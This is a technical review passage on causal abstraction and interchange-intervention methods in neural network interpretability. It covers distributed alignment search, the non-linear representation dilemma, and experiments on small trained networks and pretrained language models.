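A small example shows how much can go wrong even when the guarantee holds. A system has two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable, X3, copies X1, and the output copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. The only tested inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal in the tests.

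The proposed high-level model is a chain of three variables in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. It describes the system well if Y1 corresponds to X1. But suppose Y1 is wrongly paired with X2, while Y2 is correctly paired with X3 and Y3 with the output. On the input (0, 0), setting Y2 to 1 gives the chain the values 0, 1, 1. Setting X3 to 1 in the system also leaves X2 at 0 and makes the output 1. The other interventions on the middle variable match as well, so a model in which X2 determines the output passes as an exact abstraction. Yet on the input (1, 0), this model predicts an output of 0, when the system's output is 1.

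The interventions correctly establish how X3 affects the output. X3's causal role also includes what determines its value, which the interventions don't establish because X1 and X2 never vary separately. The AI assistant in the first section posed the same problem, because helping users also pleased them in every conversation tested.

One reply is that an explanation should state which inputs it covers. The faulty model makes no false predictions if it is restricted to inputs where X1 equals X2. Some restriction is unavoidable, because for any finite list of tested inputs, a second system could behave identically on the list and differently on another input. Restrictions also let us explain a network's normal behavior even if specially constructed inputs would break the explanation.

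The reply's added condition fixes the predictions but leaves the wrong input in the explanation. Even on (1, 1), X1, not X2, produces the output, so anyone who tried to control the output by changing X2 alone would fail.

### Many explanations for one network

The puzzle used a deliberately bad pairing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how many explanations fit an ordinary trained network, using one small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, and its task is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

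The experiment used two high-level models of exclusive or. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", then checks that both hold. The other computes "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", then checks whether either holds. Excluding alignments contained in larger ones, 159 had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each model. These alignments matched variables to groups of units, without any learned rotation.

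Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from parts of the network. They found 85 subnetworks that each compute "exclusive or" perfectly on their own. The units of each subnetwork could be labeled as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 labelings. The test for these labelings was looser, because they only had to fit the units' values, without any swaps.

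These totals overstate the disagreement. If a network computes a variable in one layer and passes it on to the next, or holds two copies of it, then two alignments for that variable are both correct. Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible because they describe different causal paths. For a claim about concepts, it matters more that both high-level models passed. Two researchers who had each tried only one of the models would have reported different variables, "at least one" and "only the first", and each could have cited a perfect score.

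Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are very large and perform many different tasks, so it is hard to predict from these two opposing trends how many explanations would fit one.

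Whether rival explanations are a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which any explanation will do if it predicts the network's behavior or helps people control it. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the answers to "exclusive or", but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which human concept the network has, because the rival explanations name different concepts. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

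*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) also treats alignment with a high-level model as necessary but not sufficient. It instead tests whether two networks work in the same way, without describing how they work. The method alters parts of each network that don't affect its behavior, to produce variants that should share its explanation. It then checks whether a network's hidden states resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If there is no consistent difference, the two networks count as equivalent.

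The method was tested on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some networks did this by sorting and others by counting. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method can therefore detect broad differences in how networks work, but someone still has to find out which variables the equivalent networks share.

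### Changing the variables

DAS uses a rotation to change the network's variables before pairing them with those of the high-level model. Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit from the previous section computes "first pair same" and the final answer but never "second pair same". It illustrates the possible effects of a change of variables less harmless than a rotation.

Its variables D1 and D2 hold the first relation and the answer, and comparing them recovers the second relation:

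| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | Does D1 equal D2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | yes |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | no |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | no |

Each setting of D1 and D2 corresponds to exactly one setting of the two relations, so the change of variables is one-to-one. In the new variables, the circuit's equations are the same as those of the standard high-level model, which computes both relations and compares them. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every one-to-one change of variables preserves causal structure in this sense, provided the interventions change along with the variables.

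That proviso matters a great deal here. In the standard model, setting "first pair same" to true overwrites one variable. In this circuit, the equivalent operation fixes D1 at 1 and rewires D2 to compute whether the third and fourth inputs match, a comparison that no component of the original circuit makes on its own. (Geiger, Harding and Icard print this recipe for setting the variable to false, but the recipe sets the variable to true.) Setting "second pair same" to true makes D2 copy D1 through a connection that the original circuit doesn't have.

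By their definition, the circuit still implements the standard model. The definition does not specify which changes of variables to allow, and they say this choice matters.

### With any map allowed, any model fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any high-level model of a task passes interchange intervention tests as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The result applies when researchers allow every one-to-one map of a layer's hidden states.

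- Somebody could list the possible inputs one after another. This is true of all finite texts, and of all images with a fixed number of pixels.
- No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state.
- Every answer remains available from every layer. For each answer, some hidden state makes the rest of the network choose it outright, without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
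- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second assumption is the easiest to illustrate. In the small equality network, the first hidden layer is the same whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). Consider a high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the first input. If the base's second input is 1, copying in a first input of 1 from the source makes the pair match, while copying in a 0 makes it differ. But sources that begin (0, 0) and (1, 1), and are otherwise alike, have identical hidden states, so both swaps must produce the same output in the network. No map of that layer, however complicated, can therefore make this high-level model fit.

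Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, lose less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer almost surely keeps every input distinct if it computes with unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In a layer that holds one high-level variable, it works roughly as follows.

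1. Number the hidden states that the layer reaches. Replace state number 7 with the list (7, 7, ..., 7), which has as many entries as the layer has units, and do the same for the others. The proof only requires each entry to identify the state by itself, and repeating the number is the simplest way to achieve this. Because no two inputs share a state, each entry also identifies the input.
2. Assign one entry to the high-level variable. To swap the variable from source state 12 into base state 7, copy that entry. The result is (12, 7, ..., 7).
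3. No ordinary run produces this mixed list, because ordinary lists have identical entries. The map's author is therefore still free to decide which hidden state it stands for.
4. Work out the answer that the high-level model predicts for this swap. The mixed list identifies both the source and the base, which is all the information the model needs.
5. Pick an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer, and let the mixed list stand for it. Such states never run out, because there is a continuum of them for each answer, while the mixed lists can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

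The spare entry carries information about earlier variables forward, so the same construction works in later layers. When the source and the base are the same input, the list is an ordinary one and the network gives its usual answer, which is why the network has to solve the task.

For example, let state 7 come from the input (A, A, B, C) and state 12 from (A, B, C, C). If the variable is "the first two are the same", the swap makes the first pair in the base different. The second pair is already different, so the predicted answer is "yes". If the variable is the first object, the swap replaces an A with an A and the predicted answer remains "no". Without changing the network, the map's author can fit the first high-level model by letting (12, 7, ..., 7) stand for a hidden state that leads to "yes", or the second by choosing one that leads to "no".

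The network produces the predicted answer because someone worked out that answer in step 4 and chose a state that produces it. With unrestricted maps, a perfect score therefore implies nothing about which variables the network computes. Sutter and colleagues also reached perfect scores on untrained language models, although these models don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

### Rocks, walls and networks

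The theorem revives the triviality arguments from the previous section. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost anything can count as computing almost anything. Suppose a rock passes through states r1, r2 and r3 while a simple machine goes from A to B and back to A. If r1 and r3 map to A and r2 maps to B, the rock has gone through the machine's steps.

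This mapping is weak because it describes only one history. A program also determines what would have happened from another starting state, and the mapping doesn't specify this for the rock. David Chalmers therefore required the system's causal relations to match the program's, and each component of the computational state to correspond to a part of the system.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because its maps satisfy causal requirements that were supposed to prevent triviality. The maps get every swap right, including swaps that create states the network never reaches by itself. A defender of Chalmers could object that the entries in those lists are not real parts of the network. But the directions that DAS finds are not separate parts either, so anyone who rules out invented parts would have to explain why a rotated direction is acceptable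 and a list entry is not.

The theorem is weaker than Putnam's argument in that it applies only to networks that already give the right answers. It doesn't cover a rock, which can't solve the equality task. The theorem trivializes claims about how a network reaches its answers, but not claims about which task the network performs.

### Cheap implementation, expensive explanation

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited set of examples. Constructing the map requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and how the network responds to each one, and Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a flexible map on indirect object identification with one set of names and tested it with another, its IIA was low, so transfer to new inputs is an important test. But flexible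 maps in their other experiments generalized to held-out examples, so testing on ordinary held-out pairs is not enough to rule out this kind of overfitting.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. In their view, a network can implement a high-level model in a very weak sense, and the harder question is whether the model explains anything. For describing one fixed network on one fixed set of inputs, they think it would be hard to demand more than a causally accurate map. In practice, though, researchers see a small sample of behavior and want to know what the network will do on other inputs or after more training. The tasks also tend to be open-ended.

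A child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces should also solve it with shapes and arrows, if she has learned the standard method and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only within some limited domain. A lookup table built from shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows.

They also suggest reading the theorem more positively, as a method for controlling a network in the high-level model's terms. However, anyone who can carry out step 5 of the proof already knows how to make the network give any answer, and needs the high-level model only to choose which one.

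Separating implementation from explanation preserves the definition, but a perfect score then establishes only implementation. Evidence that the network shares a human concept has to come from elsewhere.

### What linear maps buy

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. A linear swap changes the base state by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base, so unlike the lookup in the proof, it can't set the result separately for each pair.

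This is enough to exclude the circuit that never computes "second pair same". We can treat D1 and D2 as a hidden state of two numbers, with the output "yes" when D2 is above one half. We then try to swap "second pair same" in two cases.

- The base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0). The base's first pair matches and so does the source's second pair, so the answer should become "yes". D2 has to rise.
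- The base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1). The base's first pair matches and the source's second pair doesn't, so the answer should become "no". D2 has to fall.

In both cases, the source minus the base is (−1, 0), so a linear swap must change D2 by the same amount. It can't raise D2 in one case and lower it in the other. With linear maps, the circuit therefore no longer counts as implementing the standard model.

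This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each variable along a direction, or in a flat subspace spanned by several directions. The hypothesis is plausible partly because a layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, which makes information along a direction easy to use. Researchers have also found many variables stored this way, from sentiment to arithmetic. But they used methods that look only for linear structure, so these successes can't show how much nonlinear structure the methods missed.

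Geiger, Harding and Icard describe exceptions in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, so a linear swap of the whole plane can still replace the day.

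If a linear search fails, the network may lack the variable or may store it in a non-linear form. More flexible maps could find a variable stored that way, but they also make it easier to get a high score when the network lacks the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

Even a linear map can create a connection that the network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. It has an added unit, g, that is −1 when the subject is a man and 1 when it is a woman. No later unit uses g. The verb depends on n, the value along the model's own direction for grammatical number, and is singular when n is below 0 and plural when n is above 0. For example, "The man next to the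 counter" could give g = −1 and n = −1, while "The woman next to the counter" could give g = 1 and n = −1. The model would continue both with "is".

We can also describe the state by two different numbers, g and n − g. This map is linear, and adding the two numbers recovers n. The man's sentence becomes (−1, 0) and the woman's becomes (1, −2). Copying the first number from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model continues with "are". Gender appears to control the verb's number, but only because translating back adds g to the second number.

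A rotation has less freedom because it can't stretch the state. Swapping along the direction halfway between g and n moves n from −1 to 0, which only brings the verb to the border between singular and plural. The swap would succeed if the two sentences were further apart along g. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make such a connection whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough into two groups and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

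They also found a likely case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. The variable was whether the ones digits produce a carry. Rotations had failed to align with it, but a map that could also stretch and skew two directions succeeded. When the researchers deleted those two directions from the hidden state, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This shows that the model can add without the two directions, but it doesn't prove that the model normally ignores them, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

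## Experiments on small networks trained on known tasks

Researchers seldom know how a trained network does its task, so they can't check an interpretation against the truth. Training a small network on an artificial task brings them closer to such a check. Because they write the rule for the right answer themselves, they can generate as many base and source inputs as they need and balance them so that swapping an irrelevant part of the network's state scores about 50%. They can also write several algorithms that reach the same answers through different intermediate variables, and compare how well each predicts the network's outputs after swaps. These networks learn their own weights, unlike the hand-built equality network, so the researchers don't choose the algorithm.

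### Three ways to solve the equality task

In the first version of their DAS paper, posted in 2023, Geiger and colleagues tested the method on hierarchical equality. Their network had three layers of ReLU units, and each object was a list of random numbers. In the smaller version, the input was four objects of four numbers each, and each layer had 16 units. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network classified every test input correctly. The test objects were new, so it can't have succeeded by memorizing which objects match.

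The researchers compared three high-level models, all of which always give the right answer. One computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another computes only whether the first pair matches and does the rest in the final step. The last stores only the first object, so it does all the comparing in the final step.

The table gives the IIA of each model in the 16-unit network, with eight directions for each variable. The last two columns give the best results in layer 1 for swapping whole units, without a rotation.

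| High-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Window of neighboring units | Units closest to the DAS directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 100% | 57% | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| First relation only | 90% | 56% | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| First object only | 52% | 53% | 51% | 50% | 46% |

The first-object model does little better than chance in any layer. With more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues found some alignment even for this model, mostly in layer 3 early in training. The other two models are compatible, because the first-relation model is the two-relation model with one variable left out. A network that computes both relations should pass the tests for both models.

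The directions that worked for the first relation in the two-relation model should have scored close to 100% in the first-relation model too. DAS reached only 90%, apparently because gradient descent found worse directions. Geiger and colleagues note that the random starting point affects which solution the search finds. A low score can therefore mean that the search missed a good alignment.

Scores fall after layer 1, probably because the network has begun to combine the two relations. Once a state holds only the final answer, an intervention on it cannot change one relation without changing the other.

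Swapping whole units did much worse than swapping directions, as one would expect if each relation is spread over many units. But the search over units tried only windows of neighboring units, and the best of these scored 60% for the two-relation model. Converting the DAS directions into the nearest sets of whole units gave 73%, so the windows had missed at least one better choice. Trying all 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 units would have taken less than four hours at the reported speed of about one alignment per second. The experiment shows that a rotation succeeded where a quick search over units failed, but some untested set of units might have done better.

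A state that seems to hold a relation might instead hold the objects, with the comparison made in the next layer. To check this, Geiger and colleagues searched for the first object inside the directions they had found for the first relation. The best IIA was 51%, so they found no sign of it there. The same check gave the opposite result in BERT, on a task that depends on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Directions that had scored 100% for the entailment relation stored the identities of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. Because the equality result held up under this check, it is better evidence of an abstract relation than a 100% score alone.

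### Equal accuracy, different algorithms

A comparison between algorithms is more convincing if it doesn't always favor the same one. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained several kinds of network on a counting task. The input shows between 1 and 20 items, and the network has to produce the same number of response symbols and then stop. They compared three programs:

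- One counts up during the items and back down during the responses, and stops at zero.
- Another keeps separate counts of items and responses, and stops when they are equal.
- The last keeps no running count. At every step it goes back over the whole sequence, adding 1 for each item and subtracting 1 for each response.

Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a single hidden state forward, matched the program that counts up and down. Small transformers without built-in information about position matched the program that recounts at every step. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, since all the networks had scored above 99% before the analysis.

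The fit was not always good, and seemingly minor changes to the task sometimes made it much worse. Even where a recurrent network matched the up-and-down program, its count appeared to vary continuously, whereas the program counts only in whole numbers.

### Building the variable in

In these experiments, the researchers still had to infer the algorithm from the same kind of test they wanted to evaluate. A positive control needs a network whose algorithm is already known. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a way to make one, called interchange intervention training. It fixes where the variable should be and adjusts the network's weights until swaps there have the predicted effects, whereas DAS freezes the network and searches for the variable. The loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so if it reaches zero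 over all pairs of inputs, no swap fails.

Their smallest example computes logical "and" with two hidden units:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2 and h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2.

The network outputs true if h1 + h2 is above 1, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The high-level model has one variable for each input, and the researchers want h1 to hold the first and h2 the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying the first variable should make the output true, but h1 + h2 is then 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail because the sum is 0.95 or exactly 1, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. A single training step on one failed swap raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55, slightly changes the output step, and fixes all six.

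Geiger and colleagues also used the method on a task with four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, but the test set included them. A network with ordinary training scored 99.1% on the training set and 0% on the test set. Interchange intervention training raised the test score to 93.9%.

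This success depended on swapping digits between positions as well as between inputs. Without the swaps between positions, IIA was 99.5% on the training set but only 16.9% on the test set, and the network got almost every test answer wrong. Even when researchers train a variable into a chosen place, it may have the right role only on inputs like those used in training.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found another problem while building a collection of small transformers with known algorithms. Networks trained to 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) still used parts that were supposed to be irrelevant. For example, suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 in unit a, and two other units, u and v, are supposed to be irrelevant but both equal x. The network outputs a + u − v. Because u and v cancel, swapping a always has the predicted effect. But if the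 base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 2, swapping u alone changes the output from 5 to 6.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 transformers with added swaps of the parts that had no assigned variable, and penalized any change in the output. The guarantee still covers only inputs from the task, and setting the unassigned parts to zero could change the output. The researchers also assigned variables to whole components, so the collection can't yet serve as a positive control for the directions that DAS finds.

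### When a model fits only some inputs

Without this special training, a high-level model often fits a network only partly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an interpretation with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10.

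In GPT-2, interchange interventions could swap each of the numbers X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. In between, every partial sum fitted to some extent. X + Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

Pîslar and colleagues suggest that such a layer holds different variables for different inputs. They build a combined high-level model that uses one algorithm for some inputs and another for others. They first try swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. For each algorithm, they then collect a large group of inputs on which IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to a trivial model that computes the answer in one step and so has no intermediate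 variables.

They also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with only 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 88%. Some improvement was inevitable, because the procedure starts with the best single group and can only add to it. They also used the same swaps to choose the groups and to score them. Swaps between inputs in different groups didn't count.

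The result at a lower threshold, 80%, may matter more for interpreting other experiments. Each algorithm alone covered all 64 inputs at that threshold, so an IIA of 80% on this task gave no reason to prefer one of these algorithms to another.

### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

A list of inputs on which an algorithm works doesn't explain why it works there. *Bucketing the Good Apples* goes further by looking for what the inputs in each group have in common. *Bucketing the Good Apples* demonstrates the method on a logic task before applying it to pretrained language models. Each input has six symbols, t0 to t5, which determine three comparisons:

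- o1 is true if t2 and t4 differ.
- o2 is true if t0 and t5 differ.
- o3 is true if t1 and t3 are the same.

The answer is "(o1 and o2) or o3". Each comparison is true about half the time. GPT-2 small reached 99.7% accuracy on the task, and the researchers kept only inputs it answered correctly, so that ordinary mistakes wouldn't count against an interpretation.

The initial high-level model was deliberately too simple, with the final answer as its only variable. DAS found a nearly perfect match at the end of the prompt, where the network outputs its answer. It also found a direction at an earlier position, in layer 7, that scored about 78%.

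A direction that carries only o3 would score about that much. After a swap, the network would combine the source's o3 with the base's value of "o1 and o2", while the high-level model predicts the source's final answer. If the source's o3 is true, the network and the high-level model both give "true". If it is false, they agree only when base and source have the same value of "o1 and o2", which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%. A direction that later layers ignored would score about 53%.

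The score alone doesn't reveal this explanation. To find it, the researchers grouped the inputs as follows.

1. Take a sample of inputs and swap the direction between every pair, both ways. Connect two inputs if both swaps have the predicted effect.
2. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Requiring every pair to be connected would let a few stray failures break up a good group, and finding the largest such group is computationally hard.
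3. Set this group aside and put the remaining inputs in another group, or search them for further groups.
4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group from its properties, and test it on new inputs. If it succeeds, the groups probably reflect a real difference and not an accident of the sample.

In the group that the search found, "o1 and o2" was false for nearly all inputs. The final answer then depends only on o3, so a direction that carries o3 appears to carry the answer. In the other group, "o1 and o2" was mostly true. Swaps within this group also succeeded, but that is no evidence for the interpretation, because the answer there is "true" whatever o3 is, and swapping an irrelevant direction would succeed too. The informative failures came from swaps between the groups. For example, if "o1 and o2" is true in the base and the source's answer is "false", the high-level model predicts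 "false" but the network still outputs "true".

These failures suggested adding "o1 and o2" to the high-level model as a variable. DAS then found a nearly perfect match for it at a later position and a weaker match at an earlier one. A second round of grouping, on the weaker match, separated the inputs by o1. This round is harder to interpret because "o1 and o2" is always false in the group where o1 is always false, so swapping an irrelevant direction would again always succeed. A separate DAS search found o1 at the same place, which is better evidence for it.

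The task has another solution, "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which gives the same answer for every input. Both formulas would therefore give the same accuracy but different groups. If the network used the second formula and the direction carried "o1 or o3", the inputs would divide according to "o2 or o3". They divided according to "o1 and o2", which is an intermediate step only in the first formula.

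A single swap can also distinguish the two variables. Suppose only o2 is true in the base and only o3 is true in the source. Copying "o1 and o2" leaves the base's answer at "false", because this variable is false in both inputs. Copying "o1 or o3" changes the answer to "true", because this variable becomes true and "o2 or o3" is already true in the base. The nearly perfect score for "o1 and o2" is therefore good evidence that the network computes it.

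However, the reported searches cover only the variables of the first formula. Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive study of "exclusive or" found perfect alignments for two different algorithms in the same network. A search for "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3" would show whether the logic network has the same ambiguity.

### Algorithms nobody wrote down

Pîslar and colleagues point out that any task has infinitely many algorithms, because one can always add useless steps. Such additions rarely matter, but an algorithm the researcher left out does matter if it would mean the network has a different concept from the one reported.

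Grouping can reveal a missing variable, as it did with "o1 and o2", but only if some swaps fail. If an incorrect high-level model predicts every swap correctly, all the inputs fall into one group and the researcher sees no sign of the error. The researcher also has to supply the task and the first high-level model, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* mostly tests models with a single variable.

The trained equality network may be a case of this kind. The two-relation model scored 100%, but none of the alternative models used the distance between two objects. The objects are lists of random numbers, and two different lists are rarely almost identical, so a model based on distance would predict the same result as one based on sameness for nearly every swap. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing pairs of objects that differ by a tiny amount, which they can generate in any quantity for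 an artificial task.

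## Experiments on pretrained language models

Language models learn from ordinary text to compare prices, recall facts about cities and work out dates. Nobody gives them an algorithm for these tasks, so researchers have to choose a human concept and look for a state in the trained model with the same causal role. In the trained equality network, even a perfect score did not distinguish "same" from "distance". There are usually more competing concepts to consider in a language model, and whether an experiment can distinguish them depends mostly on its pairs of base and source inputs.

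### Is the price within the range?

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS, previously used on small networks, to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion weights. They instructed Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price between $0.00 and $9.99. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

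The researchers compared four high-level models, each of which always gives the right answer. Their version of DAS also learned how many directions to swap. They searched seven layers at every token from the price to the end of the prompt, and the table gives the best score for each high-level model.

| What the high-level model stores | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
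| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The two models that check limits clearly did best. A score of 90% can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a run that would otherwise have given a wrong answer.

None of the four models has a variable for the price itself, though a model with one is an obvious alternative. A robustness check by Wu and colleagues happens to test this alternative. They searched for the lower-limit variable with the range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, froze the directions they found, and tested them with the range $2.51 to $5.51.

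If the swap had copied the whole price, Alpaca would have answered "yes" whenever the source price was in the range. The high-level model predicts "yes" whenever the source price is above the lower limit and the base price is below the upper one. If prices are spread evenly from $0.00 to $9.99, these two rules give the same answer on about 83% of swaps for the first range and 62% for the second. Copying the source's final answer would produce the same scores. The actual scores were 94% and 95%, so the swapped directions encoded neither the whole price nor the final answer.

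The researchers also found the variable when they changed the wording. IIA was 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, scores dropped mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the state had probably begun to hold the answer word.

One remaining possibility is that the state holds how far the price is above the limit, and later layers check only whether that number is positive. Every swap would then give the same result as swapping a yes-or-no variable. The swapped part had room for the extra information, since it took up 5–10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 directions, and a yes-or-no variable needs only one. Copying the state into a prompt that asks how far the price is from the limit could distinguish these explanations.

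### Changing one fact about a city

When a language model reads "Paris", its hidden state supports answers about the city's country, continent and language. If we copy the whole state from "Tokyo" into a question about which country Paris is in, the answer should change to "Japan". This change is consistent with a separate "country" variable, but also with a state that represents Tokyo as a whole. A test for "country" therefore also has to show that answers about other attributes stay the same. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark around this isolation requirement in 2024.

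*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a wider benchmark for interpretability methods that includes part of RAVEL. Half of the base prompts are about the attribute that the researchers swap, and half are about another one. For example, if they swap in the "language" attribute from Tokyo, the model should still complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Europe". The source prompt is either a question about a different attribute or a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the source city, so it seldom contains the answer that the swap should transfer.

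A swap that does nothing scores about 50% on this test, because it is right on the half of cases where nothing should change. A swap that replaces the whole city also scores about 50%, because it is right on the other half. Both score slightly higher than that because some cities share a country, language or continent. In Llama-3.1-8B, whole-state patching scored 53% for country, 57% for language and 62% for continent in its best layers. DAS scored 64%, 70% and 83%.

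These averages are less impressive than they look, because a score of 70% for language could combine perfect isolation with only 40% success at changing the language, or the reverse.

The isolation requirement also assumes that the language model stores the attributes separately. But the model might derive a city's language from its country, as a person might who has forgotten which language is spoken there. Changing the country should then change the language too. The language model would fail the test even if it had both concepts, because the high-level model has no connection from country to language.

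### When success means no change

*Bucketing the Good Apples* reports a much worse result for "language" in the same model. The researchers trained a subspace to change the language while leaving a city's country, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone alone. They swapped the subspace's values at the last token of the city's name in layer 14, between prompts that differed only in the city, such as "People in San Francisco speak". On held-out pairs, IIA was 14.3%.

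*Bucketing the Good Apples* then groups the cities by which swaps succeeded. English-speaking cities formed one group and Spanish-speaking cities another, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. The paper concludes that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

That conclusion is probably too generous. When the base and source cities share a language, such as English, the high-level model predicts that the answer will stay the same. A subspace with no effect on the output would therefore pass every swap within a language and fail every swap between languages. Grouping would then sort the cities by language, and the most common languages would form the largest groups. The 98% figure isn't independent evidence, because the method looks for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs succeed.

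The overall score of 14.3% might be little more than the chance that two cities in the sample share a language, so comparing groups is more useful. If copying the subspace from Madrid to San Francisco sometimes changes "English" to "Spanish", the subspace carries some information about language that the model uses. The subspace may have no role if the answer never changes.

The hidden state does contain information about the language, since a classifier could predict a city's group from features of the state with 90% accuracy. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information at that point, or that the trained subspace contains it.

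### A place in a list

Grouping gave more convincing evidence in a task about position. The prompt has ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer", each with a different person, container and drink. It ends with a question such as "Who filled a cup?" Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, answers more than 98% of these questions correctly. One explanation is that the model finds the position of the sentence about the cup and then looks up the person at that position.

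An interchange intervention can distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the state already holds the person's name. Suppose the base question is about the third sentence and the source question is about the tenth. Gemma should name the person in the tenth sentence of the base prompt if the copied state holds a position, but the person from the source prompt if it holds a name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that the position explanation works well near the ends of the list and poorly in the middle. *Bucketing the Good Apples* reproduced this pattern by copying the whole state at the last token in layer 15. In a sample of 512 prompts, only 24% of pairs gave the predicted answer in both directions. The paper then grouped the prompts by which swaps succeeded. Questions about the first three sentences and the last one fell mostly in one group, and questions about the fourth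 to ninth sentences fell mostly in the other.

The researchers turned this into a rule based only on the sentence's position and applied it to new prompts. IIA was 90% for the first three positions and the last. If these four positions were equally common, a swap with no effect would have given the right answer only 25% of the time, because the base and source questions would usually concern different positions. Unlike in the language experiment, most successful swaps had to change the answer.

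A classifier that used features of Gemma's hidden state selected a set of prompts with an even higher IIA, 98%. The state must therefore contain the position and also some information about when the position explanation holds.

For a person, being sixth in a list is the same kind of fact as being first. The variable in Gemma plays the role of list position only near the ends of the list, yet Gemma also answers questions about the middle correctly. Its representation of middle positions may be too imprecise to use alone, or Gemma may rely on something else there, such as the container's name.

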